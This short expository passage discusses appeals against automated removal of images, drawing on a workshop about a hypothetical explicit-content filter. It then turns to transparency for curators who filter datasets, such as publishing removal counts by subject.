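Appeals to human reviewers can correct individual mistakes if someone knows about them. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which four participants examined a hypothetical system that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. They objected that queer creators can't contest a removal if they don't know what triggered it, and that creators learn to censor themselves. They also saw the arrangement as unequal, because creators risk their livelihoods while platforms profit from their work.

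Someone whose picture is removed from a dataset loses much less, because the original stays online, but is even less likely to find out. Researchers who notice that a subject is missing are more likely to appeal. Curators can help them by publishing the prompt and the number of removals by subject and, where they can measure this safely, by group. A dermatologist could then ask the curator to recheck the removed skin pictures. The curator can do this only if the flagged files still exist, but for intimate images it is safer to delete them unseen. Appeals are therefore more practical for receipts, street scenes and paintings than for photographs of naked people.
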